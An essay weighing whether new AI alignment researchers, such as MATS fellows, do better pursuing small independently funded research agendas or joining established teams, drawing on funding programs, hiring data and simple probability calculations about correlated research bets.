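# Many Small Independent Alignment Bets or Concentrated Talent in Established Teams

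## What is being chosen, and who chooses

AI alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control as they grow more capable. The field is young and has no agreed method. Several dozen organizations work from different views of what could go wrong and what would help. Capable people who want to join the field far outnumber the experienced people who could direct them. Those who fund, train and hire the newcomers disagree about whether they should spread out across many new lines of research, most of which will fail, or join existing teams.

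MATS is a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its autumn 2026 cohort finishes on December 4. After ten weeks on a project, a fellow in that cohort might have an idea of her own that her mentor thinks is promising. She could apply for a one-year grant to pursue it, alone or with a friend from the program. Or she could take a job at an AI company or a non-profit, where she would learn from people who have done the work for years, but somebody else would have largely settled its direction.

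She would probably not have to decide until some time in 2027, because MATS gives over 80% of its fellows an extension of 6 to 12 months, with continued mentoring and a stipend of $7,680 a month. Twelve months at that rate come to about $92,000. Compute (rented processor time for experiments) is extra. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow's account of the January to March 2026 cohort, reports a compute allowance of $1,000 per fellow per week, with a doubling planned for the next cohort, and mentions a few fellows who spent $40,000 or more in three months. The fellow had once assumed that an ordinary salary would cover the experiments, but no longer thinks so. Even with only $1,000 a week for compute, a year of solo work costs roughly $144,000.

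Jobs at established teams may also be scarce. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organizations on June 17 and found that 6% of them, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The sample is small and includes only publicly advertised jobs, and much hiring happens without advertising. But older data from MATS also suggest scarcity. When MATS looked in December 2024 at the fellows who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension, 33% were doing independent research, 6% worked at technical safety organizations and 17% had found no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did. Some fellows probably worked independently because their job applications had failed.

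The first decision does not bind for long either. *How I made my career choices* describes a path from a doctoral program through MATS and its extension to briefly leading an independent research group, and then to research jobs at two existing organizations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Arcadia Impact.

### The funder and the training program

The fellow has only one career, while a funder makes many grants and can therefore take a different view of the same year of work. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to make small early grants, typically under $150,000. It expects most of them to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest, an approach known as hits-based funding. It also thinks that the field does plenty to develop people but has too few organizations for them to work in. The fund therefore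 has a reason to want the fellow to start one, and it openly describes the choice she would face as "months of uncertain fundraising weighed against a safe job".

The new fund takes over a niche from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, many to individuals. The grants totalled just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the lead manager explained that he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable, and that some of the grants he liked best, including grants to individuals, had brought legal complications. Individuals can still apply elsewhere. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* usually runs from $10,000 to over $300,000, and the institute may hold back later instalments until it sees progress. At the larger end, the Alignment Fund of UK AISI, the British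 government's AI Security Institute, made grants of £50,000 to £1,000,000 in 2025. Each of these funders could also fund a team that already has results.

The training program faces its own version of the choice. Ryan Kidd of MATS, in the comments under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), gave its main goal as moving talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. A job on an existing team meets that goal at once, and according to the fellow's account of early 2026 the program is very happy when someone leaves the extension early to take one. But MATS also advertises that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, next to the 80% or so who work in AI safety or security. (How much of this the program caused is unknown. The audit under which Kidd was commenting covered 17 talent programs and found none that had published a comparison with rejected applicants.)

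In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers who already have a substantial body of work. Its Incubation track is for founding new agendas or organizations, and explicitly not for extending an existing agenda. The Residency will take up to 30 people a year, while a single cohort of the main program has about 120 fellows. MATS also chooses much of the research before any fellow arrives, by picking the mentors. According to the thread *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the program's acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

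If the fellow takes the grant and the idea fails, the funder loses one small grant of a kind it expected to lose, and the program can still count an alumna who spent the year working on AI safety. The fellow is left with a thin publication record and no reference from a well-known lead. If she joins a team instead, she gets a salary and a teacher, the program gets a quick placement, the team gets another researcher, and a funder looking for founders has one fewer candidate. In both cases, whether the field as a whole is better off is a separate question, which none of them has to answer before acting.

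### Agendas, leads, bets and teams

UK AISI says its alignment funding aims for systems that are "beneficial, reliable and remain under human control at every step". *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists a wide range of work, including value learning (teaching models objectives that match human ones) and scalable oversight (keeping systems aligned when people cannot directly evaluate what they do). Most counts of people in the field use the somewhat broader label "technical AI safety", which also covers, for instance, defending models against malicious prompts.

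A research agenda is a line of research with its own account of the problem and how to make progress on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual reviews of the field, sorts the year's work largely by agenda. Its entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda that aims to address concrete safety problems with light tools for reading and steering a model's internal states, without first working out everything the model computes. The agenda's theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work is supposed to reduce risk, is that such tools could soon yield monitors that detect hidden goals. A project, such as testing whether one of these tools detects one model lying, is smaller than an agenda and could be part of several. The fellow's idea may turn out to be either, and the difference matters to her because she can often pursue a good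 project within somebody else's team but may not be able to pursue a new agenda there.

A research lead is someone who can set an agenda, choose projects within it and supervise other people. Many good researchers can do only part of this, and MATS found experienced supervisors in short supply when it interviewed hiring managers in 2025.

A small independent bet is a new agenda that one person or a handful of people pursue outside any established team, with limited funding. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists one example, a group around Alex Altair that tries to formalize the basic problems of alignment so that others can avoid them or solve them more easily. The review gives the group's size as one to ten full-time people, but a correction in the comments put it at about two. An established team, such as Google DeepMind's safety team, has experienced leads, shared tools and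 a record of results, and may sit in a company, a non-profit, a university or a government institute. A small independent group can become an established team. For example, MATS alumni co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior and now supplies mentors to MATS.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People in the field call research independent when the researcher has no employer, has no supervisor, or sets her own agenda. Often only one or two of these are true.

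MATS fellows have no employer in the usual sense, but each has a mentor. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version from the years when a separate charity paid the stipends, describes the money as private grants to individuals "for the purpose of independent research". MATS's *Autumn 2026* also describes "independent research projects", but says that fellows and mentors work out directions together, with fellows gaining more freedom as the program goes on. A grantee working alone at home has neither employer nor supervisor, and so is independent in two of the senses, but is not making a small independent bet if they spend the whole year extending a method that someone else invented.

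The reverse happens inside large companies. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers listed under pragmatic interpretability, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 his team turned from its earlier ambition of fully reverse-engineering models to the pragmatic approach. The team chose this new direction itself, and its members had salaries, managers and the company's computers throughout. The Anchor track of the MATS Residency aims for a similar combination on a smaller scale, with a two-year staff position for developing one's own agenda.

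So someone could argue for more new agendas without arguing for more people on solo grants, because they might want all the new agendas to begin inside existing institutions.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, funders and heads of organizations about the talent they needed. They sorted researchers into three types that people in the field still use. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who start new lines of work, usually after a long period of reading and argument that produces few visible results. Iterators run experiments, learn from the results and quickly run more. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators who make others productive. A research lead, in the sense above, needs many of a Connector's skills and some of an Amplifier's, which may be part of why leads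 are rare.

In 2024, nearly everyone wanted Iterators, and organizations approaching 20 staff also wanted Amplifiers. Few asked for Connectors, since most small organizations had formed around one founder's vision and didn't need another. Funders of independent researchers also said they would rather see proposals within a few existing directions than many speculative new ones.

These answers reflect the views of the people MATS asked at the time. An organization that already has a direction will seldom advertise for someone to supply another, so its hiring preferences are weak evidence of how many new directions the field could use. Some funders have since taken a different approach. EA Funds now says it expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to things it would not have known to ask for.

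### The size of the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found 67 active organizations in technical AI safety with about 600 full-time-equivalent staff, or nine each on average, and another 500 people in non-technical work such as policy. In its model, technical staff grows by 21% a year. The figures are rough because the compiler reviewed team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organization. Commenters thought the figures for large laboratories were too low (one put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40, while the dataset had 30). Another noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for past years and suspected an undercount of 50 to 100%. Counting by organization also tends to miss people living on individual grants, who are the people at issue here.

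The number of newcomers is large by comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites Weronika Żurek's estimate, from an April 2026 review of talent constraints, that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete research programs in 2026 alone. That is three or four fellows for every technical researcher in the count, or about two if the true number of researchers is twice as high. The figure overstates how many people are looking for a permanent position, because some fellows will attend more than one program and some will leave the field.

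It would be far larger if the programs took everyone who applied. Many accept under 3% of applicants. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by the staff of another program, calls rates below 5% very common. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, it reports about 2,200 applications and 120 offers, a little over 5%.

Alignment research has many newcomers and few people to direct them. Would it make more progress by backing many small independent bets and accepting that most will fail, or by placing most people in established teams? Does the answer depend on experience, so that a researcher does best to train under someone else before pursuing her own agenda?

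## The case for many small independent bets

Alignment researchers disagree about which approach will work, and some doubt that any current one will. People who favor many small bets argue from this uncertainty. If one new idea could matter enormously and nobody can identify it in advance, a funder may do better to pay for many ideas that are unlikely to work than to wait for one that is likely to. Little should be lost when these ideas fail, since many newcomers have no place in an established team anyway.

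### Hits-based funding

Karnofsky (2016) made the general argument in *Hits-based giving*, writing for Open Philanthropy, a large funder he helped lead. He was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if its expected value (the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up) was high enough. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other had a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Their expected values are equal, since a tenth of 5,000 is 500. A funder who reasons this way doesn't value risk for its own sake. But Karnofsky expected the best opportunities to be risky, because philanthropists need neither a profit nor wide public approval and can back early, unproven work that companies and governments leave alone.

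Karnofsky's evidence is mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick, according to a history he cites, was the only funder of crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. These cases make it plausible that one large success can make up for many failures, but they don't show how often such bets succeed. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that survivorship bias may affect his examples, though he adds that he did not have a huge number of cases to choose from. Eight months later, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to estimate the success rate and offered $1,500 to have it done.

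Much of the essay is about cautious habits that a funder looking for hits should drop. It should not require strong evidence or a high probability of success, because good evidence tends to exist only where others have already put in the money. It should not defer to experts or conventional wisdom, or avoid controversy. It should not expect to justify every grant in writing, since its staff would then drift toward ideas that are easy to explain. Sometimes it should make a grant that its own friends support and few others do, despite the conflict of interest and the danger of an echo chamber. It also has to accept looking overconfident and underinformed. Karnofsky's reason throughout is that any rule that would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable is probably wrong for this kind of funding.

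Without these habits, funding decisions depend heavily on the funder's judgment. Karnofsky wants the funder to know a field deeply, or to trust someone who does, and to consider how much damage a misguided project could do. In alignment, the people who know the field that well are mostly the experienced researchers whom every team and training program also wants. So even a funder who tolerates failure takes up some of these researchers' time.

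### Fifty bets

Suppose a funder makes fifty grants with independent outcomes, each with a 2% chance of a major success. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one success. At roughly $144,000 for a year of solo work, the fifty grants would cost about $7.2 million, which is cheap if the risks from AI are serious.

Now suppose that all fifty projects rely on the same assumption, for example that methods developed on today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. The assumption has a 50% chance of being false, in which case every project fails. If it is true, each has a 4% chance of success. Each project's overall chance is therefore still 2%. The expected number of successes is also still one, because there are two on average if the assumption holds and none if it doesn't. But the chance of at least one success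 is now half of (1 − 0.96^50), or about 44%.

| Grants | What they rely on | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Independent | 64% |
| 100 | Independent | 87% |
| 50 | One shared assumption | 44% |
| 100 | One shared assumption | 49% |
| 50 | 25 on one assumption, 25 on an unrelated one | 54% |

If every grant depends on the same assumption, no number of grants can raise the chance of success above 50%. Moving half of the fifty grants to a second, unrelated assumption helps more than funding another fifty on the original one. The case for small bets therefore depends on the bets having different assumptions, and a funder who only counts grants could badly overestimate how well protected the field is.

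The 2% is an invented number, and the result depends heavily on it. If each grant had a 0.2% chance instead, fifty independent grants would give less than a 10% chance of any success. The calculation also assumes that a first success is worth much more than a second. In Karnofsky's example every death prevented counts the same, so a funder who applied that reasoning to alignment would care only about the expected number of successes. Somebody who wants at least one working method before it is needed should also care a great deal about whether successes come bunched or spread out.

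### Where different bets would come from

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that the field suits people who set their own direction, because researchers don't yet agree even on how to frame its problems. People who join an organization usually take on the frames of its senior researchers, while an independent researcher is free to look for new ones. He advised newcomers to use whatever combination of knowledge others in the field lack. He had drawn on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics himself, and he thought people studying only machine learning should branch out. But he warned that the most common mistake he saw among people trying to enter the field was having no account of what blocks progress in alignment, or of how their work would help.

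Wentworth also described a way of choosing grants that would produce variety. He and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher with quite different views, guessed that they would rank the same applications very differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any funding. Each would fund a project that looked valuable on the other's view, even if he thought that view was probably wrong. A funder who did this would end up with bets on several incompatible views of the problem, as the fifty-bet calculation requires.

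But that rule suited a time when money was abundant. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year, and each grant application took him about a day. Two years later the Long-Term Future Fund, the grantmaker he had recommended, was short of money and had a high bar, and one applicant with an unusual agenda complained of waiting about ten weeks for a rejection with no feedback. When money is short, funders also have to rank the applications above the bar, so the outcome depends more on their own views about alignment.

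Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, argued in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that mentoring makes research more alike. A newcomer who learns the field from an established researcher also absorbs that researcher's assumptions about what the problem is, and then finds it hard to see the problem any other way. Newcomers who avoid mentors get almost no feedback. Others never start, because they wrongly believe they must first read all the earlier work or master machine learning. Shimi considered this a serious loss because no existing approach looked to him like a full solution. He read the history of science as showing that answers to hard problems tend to come from many different attempts, each partly wrong, that reveal different evidence.

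Shimi's remedy was Refine, a three-month program in 2022 with five participants. He chose them partly for their access to unusual ideas. After two weeks of reading and debate, largely about how science makes progress, they were to spend ten weeks proposing ideas, hearing criticism and writing up what they had learned. The mentor, at first Shimi himself, was a generalist who would criticize any approach without teaching one of his own. Using a generalist also saved specialists' time. At the end, five established researchers would say whether the work excited them.

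If Shimi is right about mentoring, a training program can increase both the number of bets and the correlation between them. A hundred newcomers who learned from mentors of two or three schools of thought would be making a hundred bets on two or three assumptions. But he gives no example of a mentor keeping someone from a better approach. His own design also partly shares the problem, since five people with one mentor and one reading list have a lot in common. Mentors pass on useful assumptions too, including which ideas have already failed.

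### Unused talent and slow growth

Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) bases its argument on people rather than ideas. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research and warned that this biased him. He thinks that in most fields it is wiser to join an existing organization than to start one, so his argument depends on alignment being unusual. He also calls independent research a "band-aid", hard to fund and unattractive to almost anyone with a family or an established career. But he recommends that founders begin as a group of two to five people, with independent funding for half a year, and disband if it doesn't work. Such a group is a small independent bet if it has a new agenda.

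He begins with the people existing organizations turn away. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher figure covers those who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. He acknowledged that he had no solid method, and he based the guess on his own hiring round and on the people he had seen other organizations and programs reject.

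By 2026, the number of people without a place had almost certainly grown. MATS's acceptance rate has fallen steeply since 2022, and few advertised jobs are open to people early in their careers. It is much less clear how good the rejected people are, since the same person may apply to ten programs, and acceptance rates can fall because more weak candidates apply. One reader of Hobbhahn's post asked why salaries were so high if there were so many good candidates. A plausible answer is that organizations have a surplus of newcomers but a shortage of experienced people. That fits the larger of Hobbhahn's two numbers, but the people it counts need mentoring, which the field lacks.

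Some of the waste can also be fixed more simply than by starting new organizations. An experienced data scientist commented on the post that he had worked alone on alignment for a year and a half while many organizations rejected him, although he had led a team before and had an agenda that could keep several employees busy. He later added that his comment had got him a good position. This is only one case, but he already had the talent and the job already existed, so he only needed an introduction.

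Hobbhahn then argued that existing groups grow too slowly. If solving alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo program, which employed 400,000, a field of 100 to 500 people would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. He preferred to plan for transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, which in his view meant the field had to grow tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could perhaps manage tenfold growth in four years, but not in two.

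Growth has been far slower than either rate. The field grew 21% a year in the 2025 count, which includes newly founded organizations, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about twelve years. The case for the thousandfold target is weaker, because many of the people on those projects were building and operating things rather than doing research. But the argument doesn't depend on a target anywhere near that large. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) sets a goal of growing the field 10 to 100 times in eight years, and estimates that the number of people placed in research rises by a factor of only 1.25 a year, or about sixfold over eight years.

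Magdalena Wache used to think existing groups should just hire more people, since they already have managers and operations staff. She changed her mind after talking to a few people at such organizations, and explained why in a comment under Hobbhahn's post. Larger organizations are harder to manage and coordinate, and growing does not necessarily save much on administration. They are also slow to change direction (although Nanda's interpretability team changed direction inside Google DeepMind in 2025). And when several teams share a name, one team's mistakes damage the reputation of the others. She saw a similar pressure in ordinary companies, which tend to want longer hours from their staff and seldom encourage part-time work as a way to employ more people.

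These observations are informal, but they explain how organizations could reject people they consider good. Kidd puts more of the blame on the shortage of founders. He argues that people in AI safety give researchers higher status than founders and that some funders have deliberately held back the growth of young organizations. He declares a conflict of interest because he is a founder, and he calls his post "hot takes" with less support than he would like. One critic replied that anyone who only wants a bigger field could send people to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many of them.

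### What a failure costs

Hobbhahn thinks little would be lost even if more than half of all new organizations failed. Many of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI safety, and some would have worked on making AI more capable. After a failure, the staff could take their new skills to another group. Small groups would also not prevent large laboratories from hiring the people they need, because the laboratories offer more money, status, computing power and mentoring and could hire almost anyone away.

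This is persuasive for someone with no other way into the field. It is much less persuasive for a MATS fellow with a job offer from a good team, because taking the grant means giving up a year of training and useful work there. She may also be just the kind of person a funder looking for hits would most like to bet on. A funder therefore can't assume both that its grantees are exceptionally promising and that they had no better option.

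Funding many small groups would also take substantial money. Hobbhahn suggested a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, for groups of up to five. At that rate, fifty groups of five would cost $25 million to $75 million, five times as much as fifty people working alone.

Starting a new group also burdens people outside it. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical safety research, replied to Hobbhahn that she had put off open calls for applications because she could not have kept up with them. She said new organizations, especially those with young founders, often brought complications that academic grants and training grants did not, so she set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to study. Funders have hired since then, but an expert still has to spend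 time judging each unusual proposal.

Another commenter worried about leaks of dangerous information, accidental progress on AI capabilities, or one group doing something that all the others thought unwise. He preferred semi-separate groups under the control of established organizations. Hobbhahn accepts that there are risks, but points out that a group with less than about $50 million probably can't train a model near the frontier. A small group could still publish a technique that others use to make models more capable, so Hobbhahn wants new groups to consult outsiders before they publish.

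Hobbhahn responds to the shortage of leads by arguing that people learn to lead by doing it. He knew many people without experience who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten researchers, though they would make plenty of mistakes early on. He named two agendas by fairly junior researchers that he would have funded with $500,000 or more for a year. One used singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, and the other looked for what a model internally treats as true. Apollo's success supports his argument, but founders who succeed are more likely to write such posts than those who fail. Some of a new lead's mistakes also leave junior team members poorly supervised. Nobody seems to have compared leads who started early with those who first spent years on someone else's team.

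Kidd also says that a new group doesn't need its own agenda at first. It can spend a year repeating or extending other people's work while its members develop ideas. This makes starting much easier, and repeating results is useful in itself. But adding groups this way may not add variety, because fifty groups that all extend the same popular agenda share its assumptions. Much of Kidd's post has the same limitation, since most of the agendas he lists as able to absorb more people are established ones, such as scalable oversight and interpretability. If good ideas are the real shortage, he says, a "hits-based approach" would be ideal, with prizes for new ideas, funding for neglected approaches and more incubators like Refine.

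Hobbhahn's last premise is that it is hard to predict which researchers will matter. Some people in the field believe that a few researchers produce most of the value and will find jobs anyway. He replies that nobody knows who those few are until they have done some work, so it is better to give more people a chance and let the best ones work together later. He also asks why the right number of researchers should happen to be the few hundred already employed rather than ten thousand.

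The premise is plausible, but it supports hiring by established teams as much as it supports small bets. An established team that hires twenty juniors is also betting on twenty people, though it usually doesn't let them pursue twenty directions. The case for pursuing that many directions also requires good directions to be as hard to predict as good people. On this point, Wentworth and Shimi support the small-bets view more than Hobbhahn does.

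### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025, is a large current attempt to support a variety of alignment research. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants total £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

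The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will apply the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible. These projects are much less alike than fifty extensions of one popular agenda would be. But the people the institute chose to present are mostly eminent professors with institutional support. A funder can apparently get different bets by recruiting experienced researchers from other fields, without relying on newcomers to research.

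The selection was also more cautious than Karnofsky would advise. UK AISI judged every application on feasibility and the team's capability as well as innovation, then sent the shortlist to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Karnofsky thought that decisions made by many people with different perspectives tend to be defensible but are seldom extraordinary. A newcomer with a strange idea and no track record would be unlikely to do well in such a process.

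OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about £5.6 million or a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) says that laboratories are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of work. It argues that today's dominant methods may not scale, and that the field would then need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outside. This is the shared-assumption problem from the fifty-bet calculation, and OpenAI's own alignment research depends heavily on the assumption that these methods will scale. OpenAI also has a reputational reason to fund outside safety research, and the sum is small next to its revenue, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. The company says it had no influence on which projects won.

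The company also says its money let the fund support more proposals that had already passed expert review. So at least at that point, a shortage of money rather than of good proposals was limiting the number of bets. Another 41 shortlisted applicants received no funding.

They may have a long wait for another chance. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for the summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date. But by mid-August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed, that the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, and that it expected to offer other academic grants instead. Those grants might suit the professors, but probably not a MATS fellow with no university post.

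## The case for concentrating people in established teams

The fifty-bet calculation gives each project a 2% chance of success no matter where the researcher works. People who favor established teams think this chance depends heavily on the researcher's colleagues. A MATS fellow who works alone on an idea for a year might have a 1% chance of an important result, but her chance might be several times higher if she worked on the same idea among experienced colleagues. If so, spreading people out increases the number of bets but lowers each one's chance of success.

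### What a team provides

Alignment researchers can easily be wrong for a long time without noticing. Suppose the fellow builds a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, and concludes that it detects lies. An experienced colleague might ask on the first day whether the probe only recognizes the topics on which she made the model lie. Working alone, she might not consider this until a reviewer asks in month four. Choosing the wrong problem to work on can waste even more time, possibly the whole year.

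Even Hobbhahn, who wants many more organizations, says in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that working on a team is more productive and more fun than working alone. A data scientist who commented on the post after a year and a half of solo research was thinking of taking a part-time job in ordinary machine learning, just to have colleagues again. These are personal impressions, and the data scientist's case is evidence about morale more than about results.

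*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* gives a fuller list of benefits. A researcher wrote it shortly before joining the safety team of a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. The researcher expected the people one talks to every day to determine the quality of feedback, and therefore the quality of the work.

Such companies also have far more computing power than any grantee. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article. Few alignment projects need nearly that many, but many need to run or retrain a large model repeatedly, and $1,000 a week doesn't pay for much of that. Shared code is a limited advantage. A commenter under *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thought that a company's software makes larger experiments possible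 but small ones more annoying. Another participant replied that a large computing budget also lets people run more small experiments.

Access to unreleased models matters most for a few kinds of work, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities or deliberately giving a model a flaw to see whether safety methods catch it. Highly theoretical work may need no access. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models. Transformer also reported that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

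Researchers inside a company also have a more direct way to get their results into the systems that matter. Someone in their chain of management is responsible for persuading the product's builders to use those results, while an outsider depends on somebody at the company reading the paper, believing it and acting on it. This argument is stronger if very capable AI is only a few years away, because outside work would have less time to spread.

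A team can also divide the work. A solo grantee has to choose the problem, write the code, run the experiments, write up the results and raise next year's money, and few people are good at all of these. On a team, an Iterator who would choose poor problems alone can run excellent experiments on problems that someone else chose. This matters a lot in a field with many capable newcomers and few research leads, because one lead can make useful work possible for several people who aren't yet ready to lead research. Large employers do make it harder to publish papers or release code, though, and their teams compete with each other for resources.

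Finally, a team's project can continue when one person leaves. A solo project usually ends when the researcher takes another job, and her notes on what failed may never be shared. But a team can't protect a project from an employer that stops supporting it, and whole teams can break up. In spring 2024, many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI because they had lost confidence in its leadership. Redwood Research, a non-profit, tried to grow fairly quickly and then decided to shrink again.

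### How much better a team has to be

Ten people who work apart, each with a 2% chance, have a 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, chance of at least one success. A ten-person team is the better use of them only if its own chance exceeds 18%. (Somebody who values every success equally, and not just the first, should ask for 20%, because the ten soloists produce 0.2 successes on average.)

To match ten people working separately, a team of ten needs about an 18% chance of success, roughly nine times one person's chance. But ten people rarely all work on one project. If the team runs four independent projects, each needs only about a 5% chance. The team therefore does better if two or three people with good supervision are more than two and a half times as likely to succeed as one person alone. With shared code, computing power and an experienced lead, that doesn't seem far-fetched, though nobody appears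 to have measured it.

The bar is lower still if working apart has costs of its own.

| Ten people working apart | Chance that a team has to beat |
|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 18% |
| 2% each, all relying on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false | 17% |
| 1% each, because they lack supervision | 10% |

With only ten people, the shared assumption makes little difference, while the missing supervision nearly halves the chance of at least one success. With fifty independent bets, if the lack of supervision halves each bet's chance from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one success falls from 64% to 39%. The shared assumption reduced it less, to 44%.

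A funder could make up for the missing supervision by funding about a hundred bets instead of fifty. At $144,000 each, the extra fifty would cost $7.2 million. Good supervision for the original fifty would therefore be worth up to that much, but experienced supervisors are scarce, so money may not buy it.

The halving is an assumption chosen for illustration, and supervision could instead make newcomers less likely to produce a breakthrough. If Shimi is right that mentors pass on their own view of the problem, a good supervisor might make the typical project more solid but a strange, important one less likely. The break-even counts only major successes, so a team's reputation for steady output is weak evidence here.

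### The difficulty of founding

Several people who replied to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* thought he underrated what founders need to know. Neel Nanda generally advises people to found an AI safety organization only after gaining some experience in the field. A founder constantly has to judge what is worth doing, often gets no clear feedback after judging wrongly, and has no real mentor to defer to, unlike people in many entry-level jobs. Nanda thinks founders face these problems even when their group works within an existing agenda, and most attempts to found organizations for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) look doomed to him.

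Nanda also struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Apollo Research, which another commenter asked about, may be a counterexample. According to one reply, its chief operating officer, who joined soon after the start, was highly experienced, but according to another, his experience did not seem to be in AI safety.

Kidd also gave Nanda himself as an example. When MATS first asked him to be a mentor, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd could tell, little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers him one of the most influential mentors in the field. This supports giving people responsibility early, but Nanda took it on inside a program that already had staff, money and applicants, which is easier than founding an organization.

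Kidd also replied that a healthy field would have many startups, most of which would fail. The two men disagree less on this than it seems, since a funder looking for hits already expects most attempts to fail. They do disagree about whether the few that succeed need an experienced founder. A list of organizations, with each founder's background and an independent judgment of the results, would help settle that.

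Another critic, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, told Kidd that large organizations can absorb plenty of people. But the critic expects quite bad consequences from sending people to many of them, and would like more founders, provided that they understand the field's central problems well enough to rely on their own judgment. Unlike a company, which soon loses its customers if its product is useless, a safety non-profit can be useless for years and still raise money.

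The critic expected that encouraging young people to found organizations would mostly produce firms that sell vaguely safety-related training tasks to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such firms, compared with roughly 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The critic answered that selling these tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such firms would appear within a year or two.

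They also disagreed about selection. Kidd thought that a growing field could maintain its quality by holding grants and advanced programs to high standards. The critic replied that people who feel unfairly rejected learn to look better on paper or press for lower standards, which makes every signal of talent less reliable. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure at MATS. If the critic is right, teams have an advantage over grantmakers, because a team lead sees someone's work every week and can change the project, while a grantmaker often has little more than an application and a few references.

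Ajeya Cotra described a higher bar for founders in a 2023 comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, which fits with Nanda's advice. She was comparing different grants to the same person, so the higher bar can't simply reflect doubts about talent. It partly reflects a shortage of staff at Open Philanthropy, which had no settled policy on new research organizations and had to investigate each proposal separately. Cotra had been making grants for less than a year, and had spent the first months on applicants affected by the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors. She said she was very uncertain and could imagine changing her mind, so her higher bar is only modest evidence that new organizations do worse.

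### One outlook, one employer

The main objection to concentrating people in established teams is that these teams may all make the same mistakes. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* predicts that people's views will drift toward those of their colleagues, perhaps too slowly for them to notice. This could bring them closer to the truth if their colleagues are right. But staff who own shares in the company also have a financial reason to think things are going well. And most employees who are not very senior mainly speed up an agenda somebody else has chosen.

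If the fifty people from the earlier calculation form five independent teams of ten, each with an 18% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64%, the same as for fifty people working alone and independently. If all five teams rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, the chance falls to about 45%, and more colleagues, code or computing power cannot raise it above 50%. But fifty people working alone who all rely on that assumption do no better, at 44%. Concentration reduces variety only if people on teams share more assumptions than they would have shared working alone.

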